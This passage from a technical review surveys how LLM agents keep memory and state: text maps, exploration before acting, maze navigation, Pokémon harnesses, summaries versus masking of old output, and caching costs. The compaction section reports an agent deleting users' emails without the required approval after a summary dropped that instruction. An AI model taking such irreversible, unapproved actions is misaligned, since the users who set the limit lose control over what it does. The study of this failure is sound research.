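In *VLN-MME* (Zhao, Zhou and Wu, 2025), the model had to detect loops itself. The paper tested six models on a simpler version of the task, in which the agent jumps between fixed viewpoints. One agent design kept a written summary of its actions, and another kept a text map of the viewpoints and the links between them. The two designs usually scored about the same, but the map helped one very small model, InternVL3-2B, whose success rate on loosely worded instructions rose from 7.3% to 12%.

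Zhao and colleagues examined 131 failures of another small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, when it used the text map. In 106 of them, the agent went in circles. Its history rarely exceeded the context window, so it usually had a record of where it had been but did not act on it. It could often name the staircase it was looking for while walking past it.

GTA's harness counts visits, warns the model about a loop and sends the agent back to a junction. Zhao and colleagues' agent had similar information as text but had to draw the conclusion itself. Their model was also far weaker than GPT-5.1, so comparing the two results does not separate the harness's effect from the model's.

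The photographs probably mattered so much in GTA because text discards most of what a camera records. *VLingNav* (2026) tested different kinds of memory in a robot that had to find the spot shown in a photograph. The robot succeeded 21% of the time with no memory, 23% with written notes, 58% with stored visual features and 61% with both. *MCNav* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches by building a sparse map that stores the best photographs of each relevant object next to its coordinates, so the agent can go back and check an object it dismissed earlier from a bad angle.

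### Looking around first

These agents build their maps on the way to the goal, so the map is emptiest when the agent makes its first decisions. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, have the agent explore before it attempts the task, in three stages:

1. On training tasks, the agent works out general rules of the environment, such as the exact wording of commands and common errors. It does this once per environment.
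2. In the new task, it looks around and writes down where things are and what it can do with them. In one example it stopped after 13 steps, when it had stopped learning anything new and was mostly returning to familiar situations. A hard limit ends the search after 15 steps.
3. It attempts the task with the rules, the map and its interaction history in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues compared this with ReAct and with an agent that maps while it acts. All three had the same total number of steps, including steps used to look around.

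| Success (%) | ReAct | Map while acting | Map first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 31.8 | 39.0 | 61.1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4o (November 2024) | 75.2 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6 | 97.2 | 99.6 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 13.9 | 16.3 | 24.3 |
| ScienceWorld, GPT-4o (November 2024) | 41.3 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.3 | 36.8 | 41.2 |

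Across the 12 models tested without extra training, mapping while acting added about five points in ALFWorld, and mapping before acting added about seven more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had almost no room to improve in ALFWorld but gained nine points in ScienceWorld, so the benefit is not limited to weak models.

The general rules could explain some of the gain, because ReAct did not have them. Liu and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model. The model scored 58.5% with ReAct and 71.5% with the full method. It scored 64.8% with the map but not the rules, and 55.0% with the rules but not the map, which is lower than with ReAct. Within the map, removing locations lowered the score most, by 15 points, while removing the notes on what actions do lowered it by 9. For Qwen3-32B, the same removals lowered the score by 4 points and less than 1 point, respectively.

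A map made in advance can go out of date. Liu and colleagues tested this by moving the target object partway through the task. They used two versions of the 4B model, one trained on expert solutions and the other on recordings of agents that mapped first. The model trained on expert solutions lost 13 points, while the one trained on the mapping recordings lost 8 and was more likely to search again. The test compares two kinds of training, though, not agents with and without a map.

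Looking around first carries little risk in ALFWorld, where the agent can open every drawer without harm. It would be riskier in AriGraph's Cooking game, where one wrong action ends the attempt.

They also tried the method on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent isn't told the rules. With ReAct, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress. When it explored first, it did better in 22 of 25 games, and in the six they report in detail it reached the second, third or fourth level. The "map" in these games includes the rules the agent has discovered, so this gain comes at least partly from a dynamics model.

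### Finding a route on a map

A correct map in the prompt is useful only if the agent can plan with it. *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026) tests this planning ability on its own. The harness draws a 19-by-21 grid in text, with a letter for walls and a question mark for unseen cells. Each move reveals the five-by-five block around the agent, which the harness adds to the map. The model gets the current map, the previous one and its last action, then chooses up, down, left or right. It cannot run code or use tools. The harness leaves out the longer history because earlier trials with many old maps led to confusion and loops.

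The agent has 400 moves to reach a goal whose position it knows. The easy layout has one barrier, the medium layout has a winding channel with dead-end bays, and the hard layout is a maze. The table shows the average number of moves in successful runs without worked examples in the prompt. On each layout, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma-3-27B each reached the goal either in every run or in none.

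| Moves to the goal | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest possible route | 26 | 25 | 24 |
| GPT-5 | 26 | 48 | 32 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29 | 52 | 43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 60 | never | 56 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 106 | never | never |

None of the other five models reached the goal in the medium layout without examples, and only DeepSeek-R1 ever did so in the hard layout, in 30% of its runs.

When the task was to reveal the whole grid instead, five of the nine models uncovered less of the hard layout than random moves did, even though the map marked every unseen cell. Many models tended to move up and right, got stuck in a corner and repeated the same few moves, sometimes more than a hundred times.

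Zhang and colleagues' models made few mistakes when they had the true map, but those models were stronger than most of the ones here. They also answered separate questions, so a wrong answer to one did not affect the next. An agent in a maze has to keep making good choices, and a small bias can trap it.

The shortest possible route is a harsh standard because it assumes that the agent already knows where the walls are. A fairer comparison would be a classical planner such as D* Lite, which computes a route on the map revealed so far and revises it as new walls appear. Sandfuchs and colleagues deliberately left out such planners to study the models without algorithms, so their experiment doesn't show how many moves a planner would have saved. They still recommend that the language model set the goals and a planner find the paths, which seems sensible given that only GPT-5 ever matched the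 shortest route. Ariadne, AriGraph's agent, already works this way.

### Pokémon

The best-known agents with a harness-built map played *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Blue*, where the player has to find a way through towns, caves and mazes. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, describes the harness that lets Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Blue*. The screen shows only the area around the player, so the harness keeps a text map that fills in as the agent explores. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, adds that the map counts visits to each tile. After about 100 actions a summary replaces the log, but the map stays in the prompt. Zhang says he included the map because people build mental maps as they play and language models could not yet do so on their own.

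Gemini finished the game, but the map was only one of its aids. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the harness also supplied data from the game's memory and let the model call on separate copies of Gemini to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. Joel Zhang changed the harness during the first run and occasionally stepped in. The Claude agent playing *Red* at the time saw different information and had an automatic navigation tool that Gemini lacked. The developer asked viewers not to treat the two as a benchmark. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* quotes the reply to a Reddit user who asked why Gemini had done better: "Better framework, in my opinion". That opinion is about the whole harness, so it doesn't show whether the map made the difference.

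Later comparisons kept the harness the same and changed the model. Google reports that different Gemini models made very different progress with the same tools. In *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, Joel Zhang compared two of them on another game in the series. These runs don't isolate the effect of the map, which would require the same model to play with the map switched off.

The closest thing to that is in *Research Notes*, where another developer describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on *Red*. The developer added a tool that let the model attach permanent labels to coordinates, such as where a door led, and the harness showed these labels in the text and on the screenshot. The developer saw "immediate but marginal benefits". For example, the model no longer forgot that it had already seen the Pokémon Center. The developer made this change partway through development,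 without repeated runs. The model also wrote the labels itself, whereas Joel Zhang's harness filled in the map automatically.

Even as a single run, Gemini's first playthrough showed that a 2025 model could finish the game with enough help, and that an agent with a map can still get lost. In the Team Rocket Hideout maze, Gemini became so confused that Joel Zhang told it to stay on one floor and solve the puzzle there, but it left the floor anyway.

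## What happens when a summary replaces the history?

Gemini's Pokémon harness replaced the log with a summary after about 100 actions. Many harnesses do something similar, because a growing log gets expensive to resend and eventually overflows the context window. A rolling summary is a short text that the model rewrites as it goes and reads instead of the log. It is the simplest way to replace the history because it needs no extractor, graph or database.

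### The price of resending a log

Suppose every step adds 300 tokens to the log. At step $t$ the agent reads $300t$ tokens, so over 100 steps it reads

$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 300 \times 5{,}050 = 1{,}515{,}000$$

An agent that reads a 500-token state and the latest 300-token observation reads 800 tokens a step, or 80,000 over 100 steps. Doubling the length of the episode doubles this total, but it roughly quadruples the total for an agent that rereads its full history at every step.

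The bill doesn't follow these counts closely, because of prompt caching. A provider keeps the results of processing a prompt and charges much less when the next prompt begins with the same text. According to *Don't Break the Cache* (2026), caching cut the cost of long agent runs on four flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, write the cost of a run as

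$$U + cC + pO$$

where $U$ counts uncached input tokens, $C$ cached input tokens and $O$ output tokens. The factors $c$ and $p$ are the prices of a cached token and an output token relative to an uncached one. On the price lists they cite, $c$ is between 0.025 and 0.1, and $p$ is 5 or 6.

A log that only grows suits caching because the agent pays full price for each token only once. In the example, 30,000 tokens are new and 1,485,000 come from the cache. A state that changes at every step gets no discount. If the model writes the state itself, it needs a second call at each step to read the old state and the new observation and write 500 tokens. The table assumes $p = 5$ and leaves out the text of the agent's own replies.

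| Cost in uncached input tokens | No cache discount | Cached text at a tenth of the price | Cached text at a fortieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1,515,000 | 178,500 | 67,000 |
| State kept by a program | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| State rewritten by the model at every step | 410,000 | 410,000 | 410,000 |

A nineteenfold saving from replacing the history with a summary falls to about twofold with a typical discount on cached tokens and disappears with the largest discount. A model that rewrites its whole state at every step costs more than twice as much as one that rereads a cached log.

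Rewriting less often is cheaper, but each edit to the log still has a price. The cache works only up to the first change, so everything after the edit costs full price once more. If an edit removes $B$ tokens, $S$ tokens follow it and the agent will make $R$ more requests, Yang and colleagues calculate that the edit pays when

$$R\,c\,B > (1 - c)\,S$$

When $c = 0.1$, removing 1,000 tokens that are followed by 5,000 others costs 4,500 units once and saves 100 units per request, so it takes 45 more requests to break even. In an example from *CADOC* (2026), moving bulky outputs out of the prompt as soon as they arrived removed 56% of the input tokens but raised the input cost by 3.7%.

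### Twenty-five tokens in place of a log

*State Design Matters* (Wong, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a summary makes an agent play better or worse, using eight open models with between 3.8 and 70 billion parameters. At every step, one agent read its full log and the other read a summary of at most 25 tokens, which the same model updated after each step. Both also got the rules, the current observation and a list of actions.

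The experiments used three environments. In Tower of Hanoi, the agent moves three disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Messenger, it crosses a grid to collect a message and take it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. The words for the message, goal and enemy vary among synonyms. BabyAI has five tasks. A score of 1 means a completed task.

| Average score | Hanoi, full log | Hanoi, summary | Messenger, full log | Messenger, summary |
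|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The summary helped nearly every model in Hanoi. The largest gain, from 0.66 to 1.00 for Llama 3.3 70B, comes from only five runs that varied widely and did not pass the paper's significance test, though most of the other gains shown for Hanoi did.

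Hanoi is an unusual test of memory, though, because the current observation shows where each disk is, and the best next move depends on nothing else. The log contains only old positions and mistakes. So the result suggests that a useless log distracts these models, but it doesn't provide much evidence on whether a 25-token summary can preserve facts that the current observation doesn't show.

An oracle test in Hanoi supports the same conclusion. Wong and colleagues replaced the model's summary with the true position and goal from the simulator. DeepSeek-R1-14B scored 0.35 with the log, 0.49 with its own summary and 0.57 with the true state. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.15, 0.23 and 0.27 under the same conditions. Both models' own summaries achieved about two thirds of the gain from the true state, and errors in the summaries accounted for the rest. The smallest model, LLaVA-Phi3, fell from 0.20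 with the log to zero with the true state, so it could not act on a compact description even when the description was correct.

In Messenger and BabyAI, where the summary has more to preserve, the results were mixed. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 80% of BabyAI's door-opening tasks with the full log and 40% with the summary. On the task of going to an object, LLaVA-7B fell from 72% to 44%, while LLaVA-Phi3 rose from 28% to 52%. None of the 20 comparisons in BabyAI was statistically significant. Qwen3-VL-32B's drop, for example, was from eight episodes out of ten to four.

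Scores can differ between batches of runs by about as much as the headline gain. In a later experiment, Qwen3-VL-32B played Hanoi with what seems to be the same kind of summary and scored 0.65, compared with 0.98 earlier.

Wong and colleagues also report a higher score per input token with summaries, but they count only the tokens that the acting model reads. They acknowledge that the summariser's calls raise the total, and say that these calls read the full history. A summary made that way saves no tokens overall, so its benefit, if any, is a cleaner prompt for the acting model.

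### Symbols, pictures and drawn maps

The same paper compared ways of writing down the current state. For Hanoi, these included a sentence ("Peg A has disks 2, 1, and 0"), a dictionary listing the disks on each peg, and a matrix with −1 in empty positions.

Plain sentences were the safest choice. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.67 with sentences, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix. Some models treated −1 as a disk. DeepSeek-R1-14B did better with the dictionary (0.45 against 0.33), apparently because an empty list clearly showed that a peg had nothing to move, though the difference was within the noise. In Messenger, agents had trouble using raw coordinates and often moved away from the goal. Adding only the agent's own position to the sentences raised DeepSeek-R1-14B's score from 0.58 to 0.75 but lowered LLaVA-Phi3's from 0.43 to 0.23.

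Shen and colleagues found that objects with separate attributes were the best format, but an embedding model read the states in their study. Language models are trained on far more sentences than matrices, so the format that is easiest for code to compare may not be the one they read best.

Wong and colleagues then added spatial information to the summary in two ways. One was a picture of the agent's view, and the other was Visualization-of-Thought, a prompt that makes the model draw its surroundings as a grid of characters before it acts.

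| Share of BabyAI episodes completed | Summary only | With a picture | With a drawn map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B, go to an object | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, open a door | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, pick up an object | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, go to an object | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, open a door | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pick up an object | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.68 |

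Pictures made little consistent difference. With drawn maps, the 32B model got a perfect score on three tasks, and on the door task it did better than it had with its full log. The smallest model often drew nonsense, such as a three-by-three table of numbers for the three pegs in the Tower of Hanoi.

The map might have helped because it held useful information, or because drawing it made the model work out where things were. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues gave three of the smaller models a correct map drawn by a program. On the pick-up task, Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 68% of episodes with its own map but only 16% with the correct one, which was worse than with no map. Neither map clearly helped the other two models. Wong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from building the map, which leads the model through the layout step by step.

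That is plausible, and it fits StateAct, where restating the goal helped more than restating the state of the world. But the program's map also used symbols and a layout the model had not chosen, and Wong and colleagues admit the model may have found it hard to read. They ran this test only on small models, not on the 32B model that gained the most from drawing. The stronger models in *Theory of Space* did very well with the true map, so a capable model can use a map it did not draw.

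### Hiding old output instead of summarising it

Coding agents are a harder test for summaries because their logs fill up with files and test results. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compares summaries with a much cruder method, observation masking. Masking keeps all of the agent's reasoning and actions but replaces each command output older than the last ten with a line such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." Command output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so masking it shortens the log considerably. The summaries condensed 21 turns at a time and also left the last ten intact.

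Both methods ran in the SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. The table gives the share of issues solved and the average cost per issue.

| | Full log | Old outputs hidden | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
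| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Both methods halved the cost in most rows, and the summary never did clearly better than hiding the output. It should have done better if it preserved valuable knowledge about the code. In the last row, however, both methods solved significantly fewer issues than the full log.

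Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost. In a test on 50 issues, a hybrid that masked outputs first and summarised only after 43 turns was 7% cheaper than masking alone.

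A window of ten does not work well in every harness. In OpenHands, masking did badly with ten and matched the summary only after Lindenbauer and colleagues raised the window to 58.

### Later tests on stronger models

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, using models of up to 550 billion parameters and four context window sizes. An agent with no memory management failed when its log outgrew the window. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified for the largest model, Nemotron-3 550B.

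| Window | Full log | Old outputs hidden | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 6.4%, $0.26 | 51.4%, $2.57 | 58.4%, $1.25 |
| 64,000 tokens | 29.4%, $0.97 | 63.8%, $2.22 | 65.8%, $1.78 |
| 128,000 tokens | 59.8%, $2.08 | 65.2%, $2.47 | 65.8%, $2.54 |

The gap between the first column and the others comes mostly from runs that ran out of room in the context window. It narrows as the window grows, and at 128,000 tokens the average gain over the full log across the four models was under three points. Hiding outputs and summarising gave similar success rates in most settings. At the smallest window, summaries were much cheaper because logs with only their outputs hidden kept filling the window again.

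Nguyen, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *CliffCompaction*, found an advantage in keeping fragments of the log word for word. When the log reaches a set size, their method keeps the task and recent turns, cuts older reasoning and commands to a few hundred characters at most, and drops any older output above 500 characters. At the next compaction, it discards the earlier fragments instead of condensing them again. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Kimi K2.6 solved 59.2% with its full log. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it solved 61.4% with fragments and 55.5% with summaries. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.7 and GLM 5.2 scored within three points of each other with every method, and both did worst with summaries.

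The gap was wider with a smaller model. In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-35B on 100 of the same issues. Clearing old outputs roughly matched the full log while using 57% of the tokens. Summarising used 59%, and its solve rate was 11 points lower.

Whether either method saves money depends on the cache. Hiding all but the last ten outputs changes the prompt in a new place every turn, which is the worst case for the break-even rule. Yang and colleagues priced the same runs with and without a discount for cached text.

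| Change in cost against the full log | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, cached text at a tenth | +116% | +87% | +76% |
| Hiding, no discount | −19% | −25% | −24% |
| Summary, cached text at a tenth | +22% | +28% | −19% |
| Summary, no discount | −14% | +3% | −53% |

The halving of costs seen in 2025 therefore doesn't hold under every price list. Hiding outputs in batches, and only when the edit should save money under the rule, came within about 7% of the full log's cost for all three models. But the agents ran longer when text was missing, and none of 33 combinations of method, model and harness was cheaper than keeping the full log across the whole range of current prices. Summaries saved money at both prices for only one model, Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 7.8 points fewer of the issues with them.

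For search agents, the benefit of hiding old results shrinks as the model improves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, hid all but the last five results while agents searched a fixed collection of documents. With a good search engine, Qwen3.5-35B improved from 62.9% to 74.6%, while GPT-OSS-120B, which already scored 79.4%, gained only 0.1 points. GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on GAIA, a test on the live web. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same architecture as its predecessor, gained only 3.7 points, and the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash still gained 3.8. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models already ignore irrelevant results, so hiding them mainly removes evidence.

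### What a summary leaves out

Deleting most of a coding agent's evidence does little harm because the files are still on disk and the agent can open them again. *Context Has a Price* found that only 12% of the output was provably out of date, so masking mostly hid text that was still correct. *SWE-Master* (2026) warns that discarding observations makes agents reread files or invent code that isn't there, and recommends summaries instead. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, though, rereading added only about two fetches per run for Qwen3.6-27B. The same deletion would do more harm in the three-room house, where the agent has to walk back to look at anything again.

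Summaries lose details first, because nobody can be sure which ones will matter. In Messenger, weak summaries noted that a scientist, a ship and a robot were nearby but left out their distances, which the next move depended on. *Compress What You See, Not What You Say* (2026) describes the same problem in code, where a later edit may need an identifier that looked unimportant when the agent first read it. Automatic compressors that delete the most predictable words do worse still. In *AGORA* (2026), two such methods wrecked the agent's performance in all 17 settings tested, because they deleted the brackets, item names and verbs that make up a valid command, which are easy for a language model to predict.

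Summaries can also add events that didn't happen. Some of Wong and colleagues' BabyAI agents wrote that they had picked up an object when they hadn't, and then stopped early because they treated the task as complete. Once the log is gone, nothing in the prompt contradicts the mistake. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that a mostly correct summary is risky because the model treats it as complete and doesn't go back to the files.

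Giving the agent a way to recover the original text doesn't solve this, because the agent would have to suspect that something was missing. Fan and colleagues stored every hidden output and gave the agent a tool to fetch it, but in more than half of the settings no agent ever called the tool, and success was no higher than with hiding the outputs without the tool.

Summaries are especially likely to drop instructions about how to do the task. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a GPT-OSS-120B agent to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user approved. The agent deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions before the harness summarised the log. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. The summary kept the goal of clearing out the inbox, so the agent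 reasonably continued with the task, wrongly believing that it could delete emails without approval.

In broader tests with logs of about 100,000 tokens, summarisers and other compressors kept only 17% of such instructions on average. But GPT-5.4-mini kept up to 98% in one setting and under 7% in another, and on logs of tool use the better summarisers kept around 90% when the log was only 10,000 tokens long. Some researchers tune the summariser's prompt to keep more of what matters. Wang and colleagues found that a prompt aimed at these instructions helped, but still kept fewer than 40% of them on long chat logs. Their better solution was a separate step that copies the instructions from the log and appends them to the summary, which kept more than 90%.

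## Can an agent learn which facts to keep?

An agent's failures can show which facts a summary should have kept. If an agent completes a task with its full log but fails the same task with a shortened one, the shortened log probably lacked something the agent needed. Researchers have used such evidence to rewrite a summariser's prompt and to write a program that replaces the summariser. Researchers have also trained agents to judge for themselves what to keep.

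### Tuning the summariser's prompt

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ACON*, leave all the models unchanged and revise only the summariser's instructions:

1. The agent attempts a set of training tasks twice, once with its full log and once with a summariser that shortens the log whenever it passes a limit, such as 4,096 tokens.
2. For each task that the agent completed only with the full log, another model (o3) compares the two versions and describes what the summary lost.
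3. The model rewrites the instructions in light of all these comments, in several versions. Kang and colleagues keep the version that does best on the tasks from step 2.
4. In an optional last round, the model looks at tasks the agent completed with summaries, works out which facts the agent used, and revises the instructions to make the summaries shorter.

The revision costs under $2 per benchmark, plus about $20 to run the training tasks on the main one, AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps such as email, music and payments. GPT-4.1 completed 56.0% of AppWorld's test tasks with the full log, 43.5% with an ordinary summary prompt, 51.2% with the instructions from step 3 and 56.5% with those from step 4. Compared with the full log, the step 4 instructions shortened its longest prompt by about a quarter, but it took 23 steps per task instead of 16 and completed 30% of the hardest tasks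 instead of 40%. On two other benchmarks, step 4 lowered scores slightly, which Kang and colleagues attribute to the loss of subtle facts.

The tuned instructions may not suit other models. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave the instructions to two newer models on the same 168 test tasks.

| Tasks completed (%) | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
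|---|---|---|
| Full log | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Most recent steps only | 63.7 | 58.3 |
| Summary prompt from OpenClaw, an open-source harness | 71.4 | 46.1 |
| ACON, instructions from step 3 | 62.5 | 40.2 |
| ACON, instructions from step 4 | 62.2 | 42.9 |
| TRACE | 77.1 | 84.5 |

Both versions of ACON did worse than dropping old steps. Min and colleagues did not repeat the tuning for the new models, so the result is evidence only against reusing the instructions.

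Min and colleagues' own method, TRACE, judges a summary by the agent's next few actions rather than by success on the whole task, because an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the summary or recover from a bad one. They restore the apps to their exact state at the moment of a summary, let the agent continue for a few actions with and without it, and count the actions that fail or repeat earlier ones. A model then reads better and worse summaries from 12 such moments and revises the summarization prompt. They tuned the prompt on MiniMax-M3, and it worked even better on Kimi-K2.7-Code, though they tested it on only one benchmark.

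### Searching for a program

Chittepu and colleagues do without a summariser. They search for the update program $\phi$, while the agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, stays fixed. The search maximises

$$J(\phi) - \lambda\, T(\phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\phi) \ge 0.9\, J_{\text{full}}$$

where $J$ is the agent's success rate, $J_{\text{full}}$ is its success rate with the full history, and $T$ is the average number of tokens it reads per step. With $\lambda = 0.0005$, saving 200 tokens a step is worth as much as ten points of success. A program must also use fewer tokens than the one the search starts from.

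Chittepu and colleagues run a separate search for each task family, a group of similar tasks such as "heat something and put it somewhere":

1. The search starts with a naive program that just accumulates the history, and runs it on the training tasks (12 per family in ALFWorld).
2. It picks one existing program to modify or two to combine, favouring those with higher scores.
3. A reviewer, also GPT-5.6 Luna, compares episodes played with that program's state against episodes played with the full history. It names the information the agent lacked when it failed.
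4. The same model writes a new program from this review, and the search tests it on the training tasks.
5. If the new program breaks one of the limits, the model reviews and repairs it up to three times. Only the best version joins the pool.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat ten times in ALFWorld and five times in ScienceWorld, and the search returns the highest-scoring program. The model's first attempt met the limits in only two of the ten families. The best program then improved 26 times across the ten searches, and 16 of those improvements came after a repair. The searches took 860 calls to the reviewing and writing model and 5,948 episodes. Once a search is finished, updating the state requires no model calls.

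The 90% rule is less strict than it sounds because each program gets one attempt at each training task. With 12 tasks, a single lucky or unlucky episode changes the success rate by eight points.

### Program, full history and recent steps

A short prompt might work well because it contains the right facts, or because it is short. To separate these explanations, Chittepu and colleagues added an agent that sees only its most recent steps. They chose the number of steps for each family so that this prompt was about as long as the learned state. The success rates below are averages over three runs on tasks that the search never used.

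| Task family (test tasks) | Full history (%) | Learned program (%) | Recent steps (%) | Tokens per step, full history → program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld: pick and place (47) | 99.3 | 95.7 | 70.2 | 281 → 82 |
| Look at an object in light (19) | 98.2 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 296 → 247 |
| Clean and place (46) | 69.6 | 73.2 | 70.3 | 519 → 245 |
| Heat and place (27) | 77.8 | 85.2 | 60.5 | 555 → 172 |
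| Cool and place (34) | 74.5 | 72.5 | 60.8 | 561 → 167 |
| Place two objects (29) | 92.0 | 88.5 | 90.8 | 430 → 402 |
| ScienceWorld: lifespan (12) | 86.1 | 91.7 | 88.9 | 260 → 136 |
| Forces (12) | 63.9 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 394 → 412 |
| Classification (16) | 43.8 | 45.8 | 41.7 | 395 → 169 |
| Genetics (12) | 69.4 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 401 → 247 |

The programs cut the prompt by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld. Over all 254 tasks, the agent's success rate was 1.7 points higher with the programs than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). This difference is not statistically significant, and the programs could still lower the success rate by a point or two.

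The programs beat the recent steps by 10.0 points (interval 5.9 to 13.9). Nearly nine tenths of that advantage came from three ALFWorld families: pick and place, heat and place, and cool and place. In pick and place, the budget fits only the last two steps, so the agent forgets where it has looked. In ScienceWorld, the programs were only about two points ahead. In genetics, the program and the recent steps tied at 86%, well above the full history, so a shorter prompt seems to have helped there regardless of its contents.

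Twelve test tasks are too few to say much about a single family. On forces, the agent with the full history scored 42%, 92% and 58% in its three runs. In the run where it scored 42%, the agent with the program scored 75%, even though both had the same information, because the program just stores the last 40 steps and no episode lasts longer than 40. The three runs repeat only the test, and a second search might have found a better or worse program.

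Chittepu and colleagues also rebuilt ACON for these games. The programs had higher success rates than ACON in four of the six ALFWorld families and all four ScienceWorld families. But ACON was apparently tested on fewer ALFWorld tasks, which weakens the comparison. It scored 25% on heat and place and 42% on placing two objects, and neither score is possible with the 27 and 29 test tasks in those families. All six of its ALFWorld scores are possible with 12 tasks per family.

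The savings grow with the length of the episode. In a BabyAI task with nine rooms and up to 576 steps, the full history added about 48 tokens per step and reached 27,500 tokens by the end, while the learned state levelled off at about 250 tokens. The learned state cut the average prompt by 95%, from 3,967 tokens to 218. The difference in success rate over 50 test episodes was not significant ($p = 0.18$), but a sample of that size could miss a moderate drop.

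Prompt caching reduces these savings. In heat and place, the log grows by roughly 30 tokens per step. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, a call with the full log costs about as much as 83 uncached tokens, and a call with the state costs as much as up to 172. In BabyAI, a call with the full log costs about as much as 440 uncached tokens, and a call with the state still costs about half as much.

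### What a learned state contains

In pick and place, the program stores the agent's location, what it is holding, the target object, its destination, the places the agent has searched and those left to search. It also stores a phase, such as "search" or "pickup". The program matches text patterns. When an observation begins "You arrive at", it updates the location. When an observation lists the contents of a place, it marks that place as searched. If the target is there, the program records where, switches the phase to "pickup" and deletes the list of places left to search, which the agent no longer needs.

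The other programs track different facts. The heating program records which object is hot. The lifespan program records each animal's stage of life and whether the agent has inspected it at that stage. The genetics program stores how devices connect, how far each plant has grown and which actions failed.

In BabyAI, the program tracks the agent's position by dead reckoning. "Turn left" changes the heading by a quarter turn, and an unblocked forward move changes the position by one cell. The program also stores where the agent last saw the target. It therefore combines a state estimate with a small dynamics model, which contains the rules for what each move does. It updates its state reliably, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were unreliable when they rewrote their maps at every step in *Theory of Space*. But if the program ever failed to detect a blocked move, every later position would be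 wrong by one cell.

Chittepu and colleagues tested which facts mattered by hiding one group of fields at a time in the eight families with structured states. The program kept updating the complete state, but the agent saw a copy without that group.

| Hidden fields | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|
| Progress, such as phase and completed steps | −36.1 |
| Recent observations | −29.3 |
| Places already searched | −29.1 |
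| Objects and containers | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | −10.0 |
| Inventory | −8.5 |
| Current location | −5.2 |
| Target or goal | +0.5 |

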